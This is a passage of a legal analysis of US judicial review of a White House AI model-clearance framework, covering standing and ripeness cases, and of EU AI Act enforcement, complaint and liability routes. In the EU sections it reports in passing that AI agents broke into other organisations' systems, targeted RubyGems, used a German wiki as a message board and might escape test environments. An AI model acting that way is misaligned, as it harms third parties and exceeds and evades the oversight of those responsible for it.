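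Most of what outsiders know about the finished version comes from people briefed on the White House meetings of 4 August. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. A month later, companies still did not know who would review their models or how to approach the government, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

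Critics say this amounts to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, relies mainly on events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to them worldwide. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint in a suit seeking the framework's text. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The think tank argues that a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will not treat a request as optional.

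Some on the right share the worry. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute said the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

These events are good evidence of pressure, but they do not prove that developers legally need permission. They happened before the framework was ready, and a developer that declined to take part would break no known rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warned that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers stayed out. Whether the review counts as licensing matters in court, because the APA defines a licence to include any "form of permission" from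 an agency.

### Which decisions a court can review

Under the APA, a plaintiff must usually challenge a final agency action. The Supreme Court said in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision settles someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences. The president is not an agency under the APA, so a plaintiff could use the act to challenge what officials did to carry out Trump's order, but not the order itself.

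A clearance might fail this test, because the government can describe its answer as advice if a developer may lawfully release a model without clearance. The best precedent for a plaintiff is *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), in which peat-mining companies challenged a finding that their land contained federally protected waters. The opposite finding would generally have shielded them from government enforcement for five years. The Court let them sue because the finding they challenged denied them that protection. Outsiders have not seen the framework's text, but if it contains a promise not to use export controls against a cleared model, a clearance would have legal consequences too.

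The order to Anthropic, the government's most licence-like act, plainly had legal force. But it is among the hardest government acts to challenge because Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control statute from APA review. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or gone entirely beyond its powers.

The relevant statute must also arguably protect the plaintiff's interest. This requirement comes from *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), in which companies that sold computer services challenged a ruling that let national banks sell them too. The Court let the companies sue because Congress had restricted the banks' activities and had arguably meant to protect competitors. Judges apply the test leniently, but it requires a statute, and Protect Democracy says the government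 has not named one for the framework.

It is hard to argue that a review was careless when no statute sets a standard for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a drug safe and effective before approving it, so a court can check its work against that standard, but frontier models have no equivalent. A plaintiff could more easily argue that officials had no power to run the review. That argument suits a developer better than a safety group, because winning would end a review the group wanted to strengthen.

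### When an agency refuses to act

A safety group might ask the Commerce Department to restrict a new model as it restricted Anthropic's. If the department did nothing, the main obstacle to a suit would be *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had complained to the FDA that the states were using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused to intervene. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. He reasoned that an agency must choose how to spend limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone by failing to act.

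A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by pointing to a statute that specifies when the agency should act. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency's policy was so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. But under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific step. No federal statute requires an agency to examine a frontier model before release, so a refusal to examine one would be nearly impossible to challenge.

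A plaintiff has a better chance after asking the agency for a general rule. The APA lets any interested person petition for one, and a court can review a refusal, although it will defer heavily to the agency's reasons.

### Massachusetts and its coast

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) began in 1999, when 19 private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to limit greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts went to court with other states and groups. Five justices held that Massachusetts had standing, which was enough for the case to proceed.

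Justice John Paul Stevens gave weight to the procedural right that Congress had given the state in the Clean Air Act to challenge the agency's refusal, which made standing easier to show. Massachusetts also had a loss of its own, because it owned a substantial part of its coast, global sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimeters in the twentieth century, and repairs might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Stevens also thought that a state deserved "special solicitude" because it had given the federal government powers it could otherwise have used to protect itself, such as the power to make treaties.

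The agency replied that limits on American cars would make little difference. American transportation produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Stevens answered that governments usually tackle large problems in steps. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, found the predicted loss of land too speculative and expected rising emissions elsewhere to outweigh any reduction. The majority found standing and ruled that the agency had to justify its refusal with reasons drawn from the statute. It distinguished *Chaney* because agencies deny petitions for rules less often than they decline to prosecute, and must explain the denials publicly.

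### Doctors who opposed a drug

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations and individual doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The FDA approved it in 2000 and made it easier to obtain in 2016 and 2021. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the FDA did not require them to. They said more women would arrive in emergency rooms with complications, so doctors would have to help complete abortions against their consciences or spend less time on other patients.

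The Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already protected doctors who refused to take part, and that the plaintiffs had not identified anyone the FDA's decisions had forced to act against their conscience. Accepting the claim about lost time would have let doctors challenge almost any safety decision. For example, an emergency doctor could sue an agency for raising a speed limit because more crash victims might arrive.

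The associations' spending on studies and campaigns did not give them standing either. They warned that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. Kavanaugh answered that some disputes belong to the political process.

### A safety group, a state and a rival

An AI safety group would most resemble the doctors. It does not sell the model, the framework requires nothing of it, and the staff time it spends on the danger would not count as an injury. It would do better to sue on behalf of a member that had itself been harmed, such as an organisation whose servers AI agents had already entered. In the drug case the Court accepted that a plaintiff can rely on the predictable reactions of other people, so the claim would not automatically fail because a criminal or a developer had helped cause the harm.

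The group would still have to show that cancelling the clearance would keep the model off the market. If the framework is truly voluntary, the developer could release the model anyway, and a court could not stop it, just as the Ninth Circuit could not stop the collider. The group would therefore have to prove the critics' allegation that developers do not dare to proceed without approval. Four nonprofits avoided this difficulty in November by suing the developers instead of an agency (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

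A state would have a stronger claim to standing under *Massachusetts* if it could show a loss of its own, as Massachusetts did with its coastline. The cost of repairing state computer systems after an attack would be such a loss, and a record of earlier attacks would help show that another was likely. But Congress has not passed a law that requires an agency to regulate frontier models and lets states challenge a refusal. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to grant states standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states lacked standing to seek more immigration arrests by the federal government, although the existing policy cost them money. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that lower courts stop relying on the special solicitude for states in *Massachusetts*.

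A rival developer's injury would be commercial, like that of the computer companies in *Data Processing*, and the opinion in the drug case lists competitors among those whom the regulation of another business may harm. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. One of them could sue if customers chose a competitor because the government had cleared the competitor's model, or if officials approved that model and kept its own waiting. It could establish standing more easily than it could find a statute that protects its interest.

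### How courts decide that a suit is too early

A plaintiff with the right kind of injury can still sue too soon. Under the two-part ripeness test from *Abbott Laboratories*, courts consider whether the issue is fit for decision and what hardship waiting would cause. The drug companies in that case passed the test.

On the same day, the Court rejected a challenge by cosmetics makers as premature in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967). The rule they challenged let the FDA stop certifying a company's color additives if the company refused to admit its inspectors. The FDA might never ask to inspect a particular factory, and a company that refused could challenge the suspension then. Unlike the drug companies, the cosmetics makers did not have to change anything immediately.

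*Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998) applied the test to government planning. The Forest Service had adopted a plan for the Wayne National Forest in Ohio that made 126,000 acres eligible for logging, of which it expected loggers to cut about 8,000 in ten years. The Sierra Club sued over the plan, and the justices unanimously held that the suit was premature. Justice Stephen Breyer considered three questions:

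- Would delay cause the plaintiffs significant hardship? It would not, because the Forest Service had to approve each logging project separately and the group could challenge those approvals.
- Would a ruling interfere with the agency's work? It might, because the agency could still revise the plan.
- Would more facts help the court? They would, because the effects depended on where and how loggers cut the trees.

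Breyer noted an exception that could help opponents of the AI framework. Someone injured when an agency skips a required environmental procedure can challenge the omission immediately, because that claim "can never get riper".

In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the Supreme Court ordered a challenge dismissed for lack of both standing and ripeness. The president had issued a memorandum telling the Secretary of Commerce to help him exclude some noncitizens from the population counts that determine seats in the House of Representatives. States and other plaintiffs sued over the seats and federal funds they might lose. The Court found the dispute premature because nobody knew how many people the president could feasibly and lawfully exclude, and because the memorandum did not require the plaintiffs to do anything. Three justices dissented, arguing that the government had announced an unlawful goal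 and was working toward it. President Biden revoked the policy in January 2021.

Judges still apply this reasoning to executive orders. In *DSCC v. Trump* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Democratic Party committees challenged an order on mail voting the day after the president signed it. The appeals court refused a preliminary injunction in July because the injuries depended on steps that agencies had not yet taken when the trial judge ruled. The order directed agencies to act only as far as was feasible and lawful. The judges added that the plaintiffs could return to court promptly if an agency broke the law.

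### Announced, cleared, in use

A suit filed when the White House announced its framework in August would have closely resembled the Democrats' suit, because Trump's AI order contains a similar instruction to follow existing law and nobody had yet cleared a model under the finished framework. The government could also cite the D.C. Circuit's *Saline Parents v. Merrick Garland* (2023), in which parents objected to a Justice Department memorandum about threats against school officials. The court held that the suit was unripe and that the parents had no injury, since the memorandum did not regulate them, forbid them from doing anything or require them to act.

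Breyer's exception might allow one early claim. The APA requires agencies to publish most binding rules in draft and invite comments. If the framework is such a rule, the agencies skipped that step, and a company already subject to it could sue immediately. A bystander would lack standing, because challenging a skipped procedure requires a concrete interest at stake. The government would answer that the framework is voluntary and therefore not a binding rule.

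Clearance of a particular model would make the dispute much riper. A judge could examine one decision about one system, and delay would hurt a rival shut out of the market. The hardship to a safety group is harder to assess. The group would argue that nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it, but many models run only on their developer's own servers, and the developer can withdraw them. The group would also have very little time to sue before release, because the government's exclusive access lasts no more than 30 days and the public may learn of a clearance only when the model goes on sale. The assurance in *DSCC* that courts can act quickly would be of little help to a group that does not yet know about the clearance.

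Once a model is in use, the facts are usually clear enough for a court, but the suit may come too late. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy, and if a newer model replaces the one in dispute, the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties, which would fit a developer that submits model after model better than a person harmed once.

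An agency's own use of a model raises the same questions of timing. Contracting for a model or testing it would rarely injure an outsider. The dispute becomes ripe for review when officials rely on the model to decide someone's case, for example by refusing a disability benefit. The claimant has then lost money, the refusal becomes final after any required appeals within the agency, and a court can cancel it if officials cannot explain their reasons. The claimant could not use the APA to challenge the agency's use of AI in general, because the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990) that plaintiffs must challenge particular actions, not an entire program. The APA also does not provide damages.

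### Suits over the government's decisions

The main suit over federal use of a frontier model came from its developer, Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, use its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and the government planned to stop using the company's products within six months.

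Anthropic sued the Department of War, and a federal judge in northern California granted a preliminary injunction (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that a judge had called the department's move "Orwellian" and that two suits were unresolved. In August, the Center for American Progress described the dispute as ongoing.

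Anthropic could easily show a personal stake, because the government had acted against it by name and was driving away its customers. A citizen who feared surveillance with Claude would have faced the standing barrier in *Clapper*. The public's protection in such a case depends largely on whether the developer will refuse the government's terms and sue. If the developer accepts them, an outsider may have no case until the government has used the model against them and they can prove it.

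Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing to obtain the framework. It requested the text from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Like anyone who requests records under that act, it did not have to show that a model endangered it. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the agencies' response, arguing that the information would lose value with each new release.

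On 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages naming partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says, among other grounds, that releasing the framework would harm national security. That seems at odds with a White House official's August remark, quoted in the complaint, that officials would not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified.

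Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge may read the records in private before deciding. If the records become public, a rival developer or a state could see whether a clearance gives a company any legal protection, and so whether there is a final agency decision to challenge.

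## Enforcement and complaints under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order restrictions on a model without first going to court, and a company that objects can challenge the order in court afterwards. An American attorney general has to persuade a judge before a model is restricted. The Commission, the EU's executive, acts through a department called the AI Office. The Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states.

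Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

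### What the Commission can order

The Commission has four main powers over providers:

- Information. Under Article 91 it can demand a provider's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- Evaluation. Under Article 92 the AI Office can test a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code.
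- Measures. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Fines. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

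The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, which is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure. A provider would argue that the general EU principle of proportionality requires at least as much evidence for withdrawal. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises and make them binding, much as California's attorney general did when OpenAI reorganized.

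A company has two months to challenge a binding decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the company gets the court to suspend it. In the United States, by contrast, a government usually needs a preliminary injunction to stop a release while a case is pending.

The Commission has so far relied on its mildest power, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. The other went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor use.

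Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites the Euronews report. No restriction or fine had been reported by mid-October.

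The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The article also says the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government imposed export controls, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but it can do little if American law forbids the company from granting access.

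### Incidents that may never reach Brussels

The Commission can ask questions only about incidents it has heard of. Providers of models with systemic risk must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay, but the act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
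- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A model's escape from its test environment may therefore fall outside the definition if it causes no damage, but a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about it before a worse escape happens.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, which independent researchers made public in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and it could not confirm a claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv took this as a sign that the company reads the reporting duty narrowly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the act required a report, but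 whether it did depends on harm nobody has yet established.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but ten days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Hennis doubted that it met the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' posts on a dormant site hardly amount to serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the Hugging Face attack reportable but warned that future incidents might not be.

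A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, partly fills the gap. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. They are also expected to consider "near misses" when they reassess their safeguards, but they do not have to report them to the Commission. The Commission could use Article 91 to ask every signatory for its list of near misses.

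Penalising a company for not reporting the May or July incident would raise a further difficulty, because both happened before the Commission could impose fines. The company would argue that any breach was complete before that power took effect. The Commission could answer that the duty to report continues until the company reports the incident.

### Who can complain, and to whom

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices unsafe products, even if they have no personal stake in the matter. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act does not require it to investigate or reach a decision.

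The resident would also need a different office if her complaint were about a frontier model. Only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and under Recital 162 a national authority can at most ask the AI Office to investigate. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers some AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. The resident could use it to report that such a chatbot had not told her it was a machine. But the tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for models, so she could not use it to report that the chatbot's developer had skipped a risk assessment.

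EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. If a data protection authority ignores a complaint for three months, the person who made it can take the authority to court. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a right to sue national authorities under the AI Act as well, but the final text left it out. According to Recital 170, EU and national law already give effective remedies to people harmed by AI systems. Someone who has not been harmed but wants the regulator to act must rely on whatever their own country's administrative law allows.

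Companies that build products on another company's model have their own right to complain under Article 89. For example, a law firm that sells a contract-checking tool based on a frontier model could complain that the developer had not assessed the model's risks. The complaint must set out the facts and the provisions it relies on. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says the Commission will examine the information, but mentions neither a deadline nor a duty to reach a decision. The channel covers only models already on the EU market.

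Few companies may want to use this complaint route. They cannot complain anonymously, and the developer can see the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small company would be accusing a supplier it cannot easily replace. Employees and others who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

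The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has the most influential route to enforcement. Under Article 90 it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Article 18 of the panel's own rules requires a simple majority of its members to agree. The Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. Ignoring experts it chose would be embarrassing for the Commission, but the act doesn't let the panel appeal.

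### Why outsiders seldom reach the EU courts

Under the EU treaties, a private party who disagrees with the Commission's handling of a model can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to that party. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what "individual" means in *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963). The Commission had refused to let Germany lower its customs duty on clementines from outside the common market, so Plaumann, a German importer, had to keep paying the higher duty.

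The Court held that Plaumann could not sue. A decision addressed to someone else concerns people individually only if it affects them because of "attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, as if the Commission had addressed it to them. Anybody could import clementines, so Plaumann did not qualify despite losing money.

Under *Plaumann*, the fact that a harm is widely shared defeats the claim, whereas an American court can hear a complaint about a harm that millions share, so long as it is concrete (*FEC v. Akins*). In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries, some of them farmers, argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice dismissed the case because climate change affects everyone, and the differences in how it affected each family did not matter. A suit over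 an AI catastrophe would fail for the same reason, even if the plaintiffs could prove the danger.

The strongest private plaintiff would be a company that had complained under Article 89. In *Metro v. Commission* (1977), a wholesaler complained to the Commission that SABA, an electronics maker, refused to supply it. The Commission approved most of SABA's distribution rules, and the Court let the wholesaler challenge that decision because competition law had given it a right to complain. A company whose complaint ended in a deal between the Commission and the developer could make the same argument. But competition law also requires the Commission to give reasons when it rejects a complaint, and the AI Act does not.

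If the Commission simply does nothing, there is an action for failure to act:

1. The plaintiff formally calls on the Commission to act.
2. The Commission has two months to state its position.
3. If it stays silent, the plaintiff has two more months to sue.

The Commission can end the matter at the second step by replying that it will not act. A private plaintiff must also show that the missing decision would have been addressed to it or would have concerned it directly and individually, so *Plaumann* applies here as well. Finally, the Commission must have had a duty to act. In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate or restrict a model, so it would have similar discretion.

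Governments and the European Parliament do not have to satisfy *Plaumann*. In 1985 Parliament won a ruling that the Council, which represents the member states, had unlawfully failed to open up international transport. Parliament as a whole is therefore much better placed than the members of Congress in *Raines*, though an individual member of Parliament is not. But Parliament would still have to identify something that the AI Act obliged the Commission to do.

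### Claims in national courts

Private plaintiffs have better prospects in the ordinary courts of the member states, where they can sue the developer itself. The most promising law for stopping a practice is the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which lets approved bodies, usually consumer organisations, sue a business on behalf of consumers. The AI Act amended the directive so that these suits can also enforce the Act.

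A European body approved by its government can seek an injunction if a breach "may harm" consumers' collective interests, without proving that any consumer has suffered a loss or that the company was careless. Its approval gives it standing, whereas an American group like LASST has to argue that its own staff time counts as a loss.

It is unclear whether these bodies can enforce the rules on models. A developer would argue that the act gives the Commission exclusive power over those rules, so a court in Munich cannot decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. The consumer body could answer that the list covers the whole act, with no exception for models. It could also cite *Muñoz v. Frumar* (2002), in which the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on labelling grapes, even though public inspectors also enforced those rules. The consumer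 body's argument seems stronger on the wording, but a national court would probably hesitate to contradict the Commission during its investigation of the same model.

People whom an AI system has injured will be able to use the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, and three changes would help plaintiffs like the American families:

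- Software, including an AI system, is expressly a product, a point that American judges are still deciding.
- Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The date refers to when the product was released. If a company released a chatbot on 8 December and it injured someone in 2028, the 1985 directive would apply, under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product.

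The new directive still treats information differently from products. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's bad advice, much as Character Technologies relied on the difference between an app and the ideas in it.

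Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. An individual would also struggle to claim if the harm came from an escaped experimental model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, noted that a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control without the company's consent. He asked whether that argument should be enough, or whether somebody should examine what the company had done to prevent the escape.

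In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Once a victim had proved a company's fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused what the company's AI system did. That could have helped a hacked company. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hacked companies must now rely on each country's general law of negligence. Since the withdrawal, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, have complained of "legislative gaps", according to The New Indian Express.

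### Can the Commission act before a release?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Benifei and his three colleagues say this leaves Europeans unprotected during the testing phase. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can enforce the act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

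The Commission's best argument rests on its own guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and includes everything the same company later develops from that run. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model developed from one already on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat them as part of a product it already regulates. If they ran on an entirely new model, the Commission would have to argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that it had meant the test to stay in a simulated environment. Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the question, because the act is product legislation built around the moment of entry to the market.

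Under the Commission's own reading of the AI Act, it can act earlier than any American attorney general. It can demand documents while a model is still in training, even if it doesn't suspect a breach, and it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk without proving that the provider has broken a rule. Under the narrower reading, it must wait until the model is on the market.

California's attorney general does not face this doubt about testing, because the state's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance rules contain no exemption for research. He too can sue before a release, but he must persuade a judge that the company's conduct or plans break one of those laws. The Commission sent its first requests for information in 2026, about five weeks before he subpoenaed OpenAI, but he was the first of the two to go further, when he sued in November.

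The two regulators' remedies would also differ in scope. The Commission's strongest measure is to remove a particular model from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut that model down and is using another. An injunction against careless testing would also cover the next model.
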